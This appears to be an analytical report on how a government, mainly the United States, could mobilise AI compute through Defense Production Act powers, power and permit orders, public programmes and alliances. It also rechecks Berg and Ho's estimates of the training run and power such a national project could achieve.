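| Take existing customers' power | Possibly months | Compensation for those customers | Transmission limits and risk of blackouts |
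| Use several existing sites | Months | Fast links and engineering work | Slower or less efficient training |

### The Texas pause

Texas had been one of the easiest places in the United States to build a data centre until 3 August 2026, when its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the state's main grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately suspended its first group study of large new customers, known as Batch Zero. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

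The number of requests explains much of the concern. Developers were requesting over 474 gigawatts for more than 1,800 projects, five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. About 90% of the projects were data centres. Many will never be built, because developers often apply in several places at once. In September, ERCOT provisionally placed only 204 projects, with 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier, and excluded 373 from the study.

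The audit covers each project's ownership, expected power and water use, tax breaks, and plans to limit noise and traffic. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three exemptions: data centres under construction that already have approval to connect, those that generate all their own power, and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. The exemption for self-powered data centres gave developers another reason to buy gas turbines.

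On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits that data centres had requested. This may have affected some developers who had planned to avoid the grid pause by using their own generators, since gas turbines usually need an air-pollution permit. The agency resumed issuing permits by 16 November. The grid pause was apparently still in force on 28 November. It had then lasted 117 days, almost as long as xAI took to build the first Colossus. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December, and the state's utility commission planned to discuss the results a week later.

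Local governments outside Texas have also resisted new data centres. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, a major centre of the industry, voted to pause new applications a few days before Data Center Dynamics published *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Lordstown has banned further data centres. A national government might override such decisions with emergency powers, but it would be imposing on the residents whose power and water supplies local officials were trying to protect. Sites that already have permits and a grid connection would be much more valuable to a mobilisation than the length of the queue suggests.

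### Whether power or chips would run short first

Berg and Ho expect chips to remain the tighter limit "for a while". They estimate that a national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new US gas-fired capacity planned for 2027. Much of that capacity was already meant for data centres, so a project that took it would mostly displace other AI companies.

The argument that power would run short first rests on the backlog of turbine orders. A new customer for a large turbine has to wait until 2030 or later, and a new gas plant takes about three years even after the turbines are assigned. Epoch AI expects US AI data centres to use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, so a government would be adding demand to an already strained power system. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* questions whether companies can build a single five-gigawatt site at all.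 The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have less than half that much server power.

Berg and Ho's view is better supported for the first two or three years. Consolidation needs no new electricity, and diverting a quarter of the smartphone industry's 3-nanometre wafers would add only about 2 gigawatts of demand. A government could also take over sites that companies are already building. The five largest planned sites that Epoch AI listed in early November 2026 would have 9.1 gigawatts of server power by 2028. That would be more than Berg and Ho's project needs, if the project could spread its work over all five.

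Power could become the tighter limit around 2030, when new fabs would be producing many more chips. By Dylan Patel's figures, the EUV machines in use by the end of that year could support 200 gigawatts of new AI chips annually if they made nothing else. Chipmakers would not give all their machines to AI, but even half of that output would require about 100 gigawatts of new power a year, which is roughly the current world demand for gas-fired capacity. GE Vernova plans to build 30 gigawatts of turbines in 2030. A government that financed new fabs in 2027 would therefore have to order turbines and transformers at about the same time, or find other sources of power such as solar panels and batteries, to have enough power to run the chips.

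## Government powers and public compute programmes so far

A US president could start a compute mobilisation under existing laws. These laws are most useful for putting one buyer ahead of others inside the United States and less useful for funding new factories. They do not bind the foreign companies that make most of the world's AI chips. Several governments have started programmes to build their own AI computing power, but these have so far delivered very little compared with private companies.

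### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act became law in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Its central provision, the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require any company that can fill a national defence order to accept it and fill it before other orders. The Commerce Department runs the system, which has two priority ratings. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. DX is for the few programmes that the Pentagon's leaders consider most urgent. A company with a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a rated order for a server also gives priority to the orders for its power supplies and cables.

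If the government placed a DX order with Nvidia for a million AI chips, Microsoft, Meta and other customers would have to wait for theirs. A rating therefore changes who gets supplied first without adding to the total supply. It would probably be most valuable for gas turbines and transformers from American factories, because new customers otherwise wait years for them. It would lose much of its value if the government used it widely, since all DX orders rank equally.

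The law has several limits. It excludes contracts of employment, so the government could not use it to move chip engineers from one company to another. Before using it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can also refuse a rated order for something it doesn't supply. The maximum penalty for a wilful violation is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a company of Nvidia's size, so the prison term would presumably be the stronger deterrent for its executives.

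The most important limit is geographical. Nvidia designs its chips in California but buys the wafers from TSMC in Taiwan, where an American priority rating has no legal force, so Washington can only ask for its orders to go first. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set out how American buyers could seek help in getting defence items from Canada, Australia, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands matters because ASML makes its EUV machines there. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were not on the 2014 list. The Pentagon has since signed supply arrangements with South Korea and Japan, but these are voluntary, so each government can decide whether to put an American order first.

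### Money for new capacity

Title III of the Act lets the government expand production by offering suppliers loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and commitments to buy their output, including the output of a new fab.

Funding under the Act has been small by the standards of the chip industry. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and $10 billion of that was for the pandemic. TSMC planned to invest four times that total in 2026 alone. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, with chemicals, minerals and munitions the largest items listed. Even that is less than the $44 billion Epoch AI estimates for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Most federal money for chip factories has come from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion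 for them.

Title III also limits spending. The fund can carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next, and purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall need an act of Congress. The president can waive some of these requirements in a national emergency, as President Trump did in March 2020 for medical supplies. An emergency waiver would lift those requirements for an AI programme, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

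### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's provisions are temporary, and Congress has recently renewed those provisions for only a few months at a time. They lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026, 30 September 2026 and 11 December 2026. The latest extension was part of a stopgap budget that became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

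The government would keep some of its powers if the Defense Production Act lapsed. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot award new rated contracts during a lapse, but can arguably keep placing orders under existing ones. The president's separate power to prioritise equipment that would increase domestic energy supplies continues even if the rest of the Act expires, according to a note in the U.S. Code. A programme could therefore still get priority for turbines and transformers for power plants, if the president found that they were scarce and that the plants could not reasonably be built without the order.

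The stopgap budget could be a bigger obstacle than the expiry date. It bars agencies from using its money to start projects that Congress did not fund in fiscal year 2026, and bars the Pentagon from starting new production or raising production rates (Congressional Record, 2026). A president who wanted to mobilise in autumn 2026 could have issued priority ratings at once, but would have needed Congress to pay for much of what they covered. Congress may extend these conditions. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another stopgap, possibly lasting until January or March 2027, among the likely outcomes in December.

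A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031. The bill would raise the cap on the fund to $2 billion and allow priority orders only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service notes that this limit could restrict the president's discretion. It might not restrict an AI programme much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The bill had no counterpart in the Senate by August 2026.

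### Taking over private chips

Consolidating computing power requires chips that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others already own. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

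The Military Selective Service Act still allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for articles that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. It is unclear whether time on a computer counts as an article. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The five largest American developers were using 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, which would cost about $120 billion at an assumed $20,000 each.

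The government might be able to secure computing power without owning the chips. The section of the Defense Production Act that creates priority ratings also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". Congress added "services" in 1991. Cloud computing is a service, so an allocation order might require Amazon or Microsoft to reserve some of its data centre capacity for the programme. Officials have used allocation far less than priority ratings, and a company told to cut off millions of paying customers would have strong reason to challenge the order in court.

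Companies could also agree to pool their chips. The Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, with some protection from antitrust law, and this provision is one of the few that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A voluntary agreement would probably be quicker than a contested order, at least if the government paid well and the companies believed it would otherwise compel them.

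### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The government came closest to using the Act against an AI developer in February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models without restrictions, but Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unless the company gave way by that Friday, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Act.

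Reporters described the threat in two ways that differ legally. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to use the existing software without the company's agreement, while Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that they threatened to make the company adapt its model to the military's needs. Priority access to an existing product is close to what the Act has always provided, but an order to create a different product is harder to defend because the Commerce Department's rules allow a company to refuse an order for something it does not supply.

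When the deadline passed, Hegseth chose the supply-chain label, so the dispute did not settle how far the Act reaches. The same distinction between existing and new products would probably help the government in a dispute over chips. Cloud companies already rent out computing power, so they could not easily claim that a request for more of it was a request for a new product.

The government has used the Act on AI developers, but only to get information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A government consolidating compute would probably want a similar reporting requirement, since it would need to know which chips were where before it could reassign them.

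### Electricity and permits

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections or deliver electricity where it is needed. The secretary can issue these orders in wartime or after finding an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity or a sudden rise in demand. An order that might conflict with environmental law can last no more than 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

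The Energy Department used Section 202(c) in May 2025 to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units of the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania open just before their owners planned to close them. The plants have a combined capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts. The department repeatedly renewed the orders into 2026. These cases show that the government can preserve enough power for a data centre within days. It can use Section 202(c) for the electrical equivalent of consolidation and diversion, by keeping an old plant open or sending its output elsewhere, but not to create new turbines or transmission lines.

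The main federal measure on construction is an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and related power plants, grid equipment and chip factories. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews, simplify permits under the clean air and water laws, and open federal land to developers. The next day the Energy Department named four sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, both built to make material for nuclear weapons. The department hoped to have data centres operating on its land by the end of 2027.

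This order supports expansion, but only federal agencies have to follow it. It does not override state grid rules or county zoning, and neither the Texas pause nor Loudoun County's vote was a federal decision. Data centres on federal land avoid some local permits, but they still need a power line or their own generators.

| Power | Route it serves | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| DO and DX ratings | Diversion of chips, turbines and other goods | Factories abroad, or goods nobody can make in time |
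| Allocation orders | Consolidation, by reserving cloud capacity | Data centres outside US jurisdiction |
| Title III funding | Expansion of factories | More than Congress is willing to fund |
| Section 202(c) orders | Consolidation and diversion of electricity | Power plants and lines that do not exist |
| 2025 permit order | Expansion of data centres and power supply | State and local rules, equipment queues |

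### What the US-China commission recommended

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as humans in every area of thought, and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defence to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

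The contracts would probably matter more than the rating, because annual budgets make it hard to promise a supplier several years of orders. The DX rating would move AI orders ahead of most military ones, but it would not bind foreign chip and memory makers. It would also cover the whole "ecosystem", so if several AI companies held rated contracts for the same chips, the rating would not determine whose orders came first.

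Congress had not created the programme by the end of 2025. Instead, the defence law it passed that December required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. The stopgap budget of September 2026 restricted new projects, which made it harder for an agency to start anything similar without a specific decision by Congress.

### What public programmes have delivered

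President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. He ordered the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, and to show within 270 days (by 21 August 2026) that the platform worked for at least one scientific problem. The order provided no money. In December, the department announced $320 million for the mission.

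Much of the mission's new computing power comes from machines that the department announced a month before the order. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is to get Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and later Solstice, with 100,000. The department expected Equinox in the first half of 2026 and Lux, an AMD-based machine at Oak Ridge, early that year. The mission's purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to train the largest possible model. Its $320 million would pay for about 7 megawatts of data centre at Epoch AI's price per megawatt.

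The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025. It planned four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. The formal competition, planned for late 2025, was delayed until 2026. Five sites full of Blackwell chips would need roughly 0.9 gigawatts of server power and cost about $40 billion, nearly twice the fund, so private investors would have to pay for much of the programme.

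Europe has one large public machine, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips. The EU's supercomputing body chose the site in June 2022, and the machine opened 39 months later, in September 2025.

The British government published its *Compute Roadmap* in July 2025 and promised up to £2 billion for public computing. More than £1 billion of that is for the AI Research Resource, a group of machines for researchers, which the government wants to expand from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. An AI exaflop is 10^18 low-precision operations a second. The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips and provides almost all of the original 21 exaflops. At that rate, the target would require about 109,000 such chips. xAI had nearly that many at its first Colossus data centre in September 2024.

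Japan has focused more on making chips. In November 2024 its government announced a plan to provide ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for AI and semiconductors by 2030. The main beneficiary is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025, showed working 2-nanometre transistors that July and aims for mass production in 2027. That would be five years after its founding, about as long as Epoch AI expects a new leading-edge fab to take. Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips.

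| Programme | Months to November 2026 | Public money announced | Promised capacity | Running by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | 12 | $320 million at first | 110,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne, plus other machines | 10,000 of those chips, if Equinox opened on time |
| EU AI gigafactories | 21 | €20 billion | 400,000 to 500,000 advanced chips | None |
| UK Compute Roadmap | 16 | Up to £2 billion | About 109,000 H100-equivalents by 2030 | About 5,400, from an earlier programme |
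| Japan's AI and chip plan | 24 | ¥10 trillion | 2-nanometre chips from 2027 | About 6,100, from an earlier programme |

The three machines that were certainly running, JUPITER, Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0, together have about 36,000 H100-equivalents. Equinox would add about 23,000 if it opened on time. The total would then be 59,000, roughly 4% of the 1.5 million or so at Colossus 2, a single private site, in November 2026. Governments had planned the first three machines before announcing the programmes in the table, so those programmes account for little of their capacity.

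These programmes are weak evidence of how fast a government could act in an emergency. None was a crash effort, and most exist to give scientists access to chips they could not otherwise afford. Under ordinary public procurement, the EU took more than a year to get from an announcement to a formal competition, while xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. A mobilisation would have to bypass ordinary procurement, most likely by buying from companies that already had sites and equipment.

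### China's programme for chips and lithography

China is closer to a state-led mobilisation, although it started from a weaker position. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. In May 2024 the Chinese government created the third stage of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion, according to Reuters. That is the largest stage so far, but the fund will spend it over many years, and TSMC planned to invest more than that in 2026 alone.

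Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, and Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes across the country. People involved called the effort China's version of the Manhattan Project. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

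Both dates are ambitious. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers did not sell chips made with it until 2019. China already knows that the method works, and it can study parts from older ASML machines and hire people who have built them. Precise mirrors are still difficult to make, as they are for ASML. Even if one machine makes a working chip in 2028, China would still be far from having the hundreds of reliable machines that the rest of the industry already has.

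China's government has also used its power as a buyer. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The policy gives Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market, much as a purchase commitment under Title III would. It probably reduces the country's computing power in the short term, because Chinese factories cannot yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Beijing seems willing to accept less compute now in return for a supply that foreign governments cannot cut off.

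### Multinational projects

An alliance could reach suppliers outside American jurisdiction. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies carry out the largest training runs in a public-private partnership. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it and gradually increase their investment if it worked. They would then absorb the remaining national and company projects and finally seek agreements with their adversaries.

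Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one that a single country or company controlled. Its main attraction for members would be access to advanced chips. He also argues that almost no company could afford the training. He projects that a training run in 2030 might use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 400 times as much as Grok 4, on tens of millions of H100-equivalents drawing 5 gigawatts. The cost argument has weakened since 2024, because the four largest American cloud and internet companies alone now plan to invest as much as $740 billion in a year.

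Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI and would slow or stop development elsewhere. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a plan for a European "CERN for AI", which is meant to help Europe catch up and would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years.

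The practical case for pooling is that AI chips depend on suppliers in several countries, including the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. Japan makes most of the light-sensitive chemicals that EUV printing requires. Each government could use its own laws at home, but that wouldn't give it control of the rest of the supply chain. In September 2025, for example, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers soon ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

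Pooling also takes time. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949. CERN's main steps after that were:

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| February 1952 | Eleven countries set up a provisional council | 2 years 2 months |
| October 1952 | The council chooses Geneva | 2 years 10 months |
| July 1953 | Member states sign the founding convention | 3 years 7 months |
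| September 1954 | Enough countries ratify it for CERN to exist | 4 years 9 months |
| 1957 | The first accelerator starts | More than 7 years |
| November 1959 | The main accelerator starts | Almost 10 years |

CERN saved a few months by starting construction in May 1954, before ratification was complete. If the computing power that AI companies add each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, the quarterly additions would be almost 80 times as large after four years and nine months. That pace is unlikely to last so long, but even much slower growth would make a new institution's plans out of date before it opened.

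CERN's timeline may be too pessimistic a guide, because its members were not in a hurry and had to create an institution from scratch. Europe's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, is a closer comparison. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in March 2017, the EU legally established it 18 months later, and its first machine opened in Slovenia in April 2021, about four years after the declaration.

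Allies have moved much faster in wartime. The United States and Britain announced joint boards to share out munitions and raw materials in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. They could act this quickly because the boards divided goods that each country was already producing, and no parliament had to ratify a treaty. An AI alliance could similarly agree which buyers get EUV machines, memory and wafers first, while leaving the factories and data centres with their present owners. This would be much more limited than the single shared project that Belfield has in mind, and the members would still have to settle who can use the finished system.

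## Estimates of how much compute a national project could gather

In the main published estimate, from July 2025, Berg and Ho concluded that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest known run at the time. They estimated that such a run would be about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the country's AI chips under one organisation would account for about one of those years, even if the power supply grew no faster. They assumed ample money and political support, so the estimate is of what the hardware would allow rather than what a government is likely to do.

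Berg and Ho's estimate of the size of the training run is still reasonably accurate, but their estimate of the electricity it would need is much too low. Private spending has since exceeded the public budget they envisaged.

### A budget and a stock of chips

Berg and Ho made the calculation in two ways. One starts with a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, which is the same share of GDP that NASA received at the height of the Apollo program.

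| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | – | $244 billion |
| Share spent on computing hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 2.2 × 10^10 | 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s from the first year's chips |
| Three years of purchases, with 30% more compute per dollar each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Length of the run (100 days) | 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP at full speed |
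| Share of the peak actually achieved | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast | 2 | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

The price in the third row is about $45,000 per H100. Adding the other 20% of the budget and allowing for one year's improvement gives Berg and Ho's project a price of about $43,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026. Newer figures give a lower price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip that counts as 2.53 H100s, at 2,090 watts, so a gigawatt of server power runs about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, each costs about $36,000. The budget would therefore buy roughly 20% more computing power than Berg and Ho assumed.

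Their other calculation starts with the chips. They multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023 and 2024 by the US share of the world's AI compute and subtracted four-year depreciation, which left $99 billion of hardware already in the country. They then extended Nvidia's sales trend, which added an average of $230 billion a year. Together, the existing and new hardware would amount to about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they said could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

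### Checking the arithmetic

The 27 million chips would fall well short of 3 × 10^29 FLOP under the assumptions in the table. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so:

27 million × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP

To reach 3 × 10^29, the chips would have to achieve 65% of their peak or run for 162 days. Berg and Ho do not explain the difference. Their estimate of the number of chips may also be slightly high. At the prices in the table, with equal spending each year, the money would buy about 23 million chips. It would buy more if most of the spending came in the later years, when chips are cheaper, which is likely because Nvidia's sales are rising.

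An older report, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, supports a figure of this size. It pairs 20 million H100-equivalents with a training run of 10^29 FLOP, and 100 million with a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Scaling each pair linearly to 27 million chips gives 1.4 × 10^29 and 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP.

Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between their two results. With the chip calculation corrected, the results are 1.2 and 1.8 × 10^29, and about 1.5 × 10^29 would be a better central figure. The correction changes the timing by only about two months, because training compute has been growing about fivefold a year and would grow from 1.5 to 2 × 10^29 in that time.

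The growth rate makes more difference to the claim that the project would be two years early. Berg and Ho compared the project with an earlier analysis that assumed fourfold annual growth. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If training compute grew fourfold a year from that level, companies would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029, nearly two years after the project. At Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold growth, they would get there in spring 2029, only 15 months after the project. The true lead could be longer or shorter, because companies have disclosed little about their largest training runs since early 2025.

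The end of 2027 is also a tight deadline. A 100-day run has to start by late September to finish in time, so chips delivered in the last quarter of the year, which would be the largest quarter because sales are growing, would arrive too late. A run that used every chip bought in the three years could not finish before April 2028.

### The power estimate

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. They start from the 10.2 kilowatts that a server with eight H100s draws, assume chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and add 10% for cooling and other overheads. They then multiply by the 40% utilisation they used for the training run.

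That last step is almost certainly a mistake. A utilisation of 40% means the chips do 40% of the arithmetic they could do at peak. But they use far more than 40% of their peak power, because they keep drawing electricity while they wait for data, as do the memory and network equipment. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, even with idle time and maintenance included. A training run that keeps all the chips busy would probably draw more than that average, and the power supply has to cover the peaks.

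Without the utilisation factor, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts. Even this may be too low, because it works out to about 620 watts of server power per H100-equivalent, while the GB200 needs about 830. The figure would therefore hold only if many of the chips were newer than Blackwell. Epoch AI also normally adds 20% to 40% for cooling and other overheads at peak load, which would raise the total to between 20 and 24 gigawatts.

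A power requirement of 18.5 gigawatts weakens Berg and Ho's case that power would not be an obstacle. The new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which they thought would be enough, would cover less than half of it. The five largest planned data centres, with 9.1 gigawatts of server power by 2028, would hold only a little over half of the project's chips.

Generating equipment would still cost only about $20 billion at Berg and Ho's price, less than a tenth of one year's budget. Getting enough power in one place would be harder. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks already had a combined 20.4 gigawatts in November 2026, but some are abroad and many are small. A run on 27 million chips would have to link dozens of sites, and engineers would have to keep the connections between them from slowing it down.

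### What consolidation is worth

Berg and Ho thought consolidation would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five. Newer estimates of who uses the world's chips suggest a slightly larger multiple. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone 10% to 15%. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were already running.

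The rest of the world's AI compute has many uses. Google and Meta need a large part of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google rents much of its own to other companies. Smaller developers run language models, including open-weight models that anyone can download, and others work on images, biology or robotics.

How much a government would gain depends on how many of these users it displaced. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 and assumes that 75% of the world's AI chips are in the United States. The 75% figure is the US share of performance in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers a sample of large machines, so the US share of all AI chips could be different.

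| Chips brought together | H100-equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Time the trend takes to grow that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 3.5 million | 2 | 5 months |
| The same three plus the AI laboratories of Google and Meta | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 9 months |
| All AI chips running in the United States | 9–12 million | 5–7 | 12–14 months |
| All AI chips running in the world | 12–16 million | 7–9 | 14–17 months |

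Taking over only the leading laboratories would gain the government less than a year. To gain more, it would also have to take chips from cloud customers and from Google's and Meta's advertising businesses.

These multiples assume that the project divides its chips between training, experiments and services in the same proportions as OpenAI. The project could do a much larger training run if it gave up the other uses. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of the company's compute.

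A government that put all 9 to 12 million American chips on one training run for 100 days would get 6 to 8 × 10^28 FLOP, or 120 to 160 times as much as Grok 4 used. This estimate is an upper limit, because the chips are of many types in many places, and engineers would need months to make them work together. If the compute companies use for training grew fivefold a year, they would reach the same amount about three years after Grok 4.

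Berg and Ho's two-year lead also depends on concentrating chips in a single training run. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that, if the trend held, the largest run two years later would use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho's project would use 27 million, about 11 times as many. Consolidation accounts for a factor of four or five, and the remaining factor of two or three would have to come from devoting a larger share of the chips to one run. The project's budget of $244 billion a year does not contribute to the increase, because it is in line with what Nvidia's American customers were already on course to spend.

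If the project used all the chips this way, it could not test new ideas during the run, and customers would lose their service. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world could serve grows only three- to fourfold. Taking chips from customers would therefore become more disruptive each year.

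Consolidation will also bring smaller gains if the leading companies keep growing faster than the rest of the industry. In 2025 OpenAI's compute quadrupled while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that at those rates, two companies with a combined 20% of the world's compute would have about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. If OpenAI's share doubled, pooling every American chip would multiply its compute by about three instead of five to seven, and would gain seven to nine months.

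### What public money would still add

The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, three times the yearly budget in Berg and Ho's calculation. Epoch AI expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so another $244 billion would increase it by about a quarter. If factories could fill all the extra orders, the compute added that year would also rise by about a quarter. The market now grows by that much in about three months.

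In the short run, factories could not fill most of those orders, because memory and the most advanced wafers are nearly sold out. If the supply of chips were completely fixed, prices would rise by 24%, so buyers would spend $1.24 trillion on hardware that would otherwise have cost $1 trillion, and the world would gain no extra compute. Something similar happened on a small scale in the first months of 2026, when the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%. If Berg and Ho's project had to pay 30% more for its hardware, its budget would cover a run of 0.9 × 10^29 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^29.

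With a fifth of all spending, the project could still buy about a fifth of the new chips. The world's stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so about 13 million were new. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's trend, they would come to about 33 million. A fifth of that is about 6.5 million, nearly four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Public money would thus mainly consolidate chips in the project by outbidding other buyers, and the government would not need to requisition any.

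Public money could add more if private investment stopped growing. Suppose AI investment reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then levelled off. The leading companies could keep quadrupling their compute for a while by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that once they had most of it, investment would have to more than double every year to sustain that growth. To make up the difference, a government would have to provide over $1 trillion in the first year, or about 3% of GDP.

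### How many chips there would be by the end of 2027

The number of chips has also grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. Adding 33 million chips in 2026 would bring the world's total to about 53 million by the end of the year. If three-quarters were in the United States, the country would have about 40 million, with more than 30 million of them running. Berg and Ho expected the country to reach 27 million at the end of 2027.

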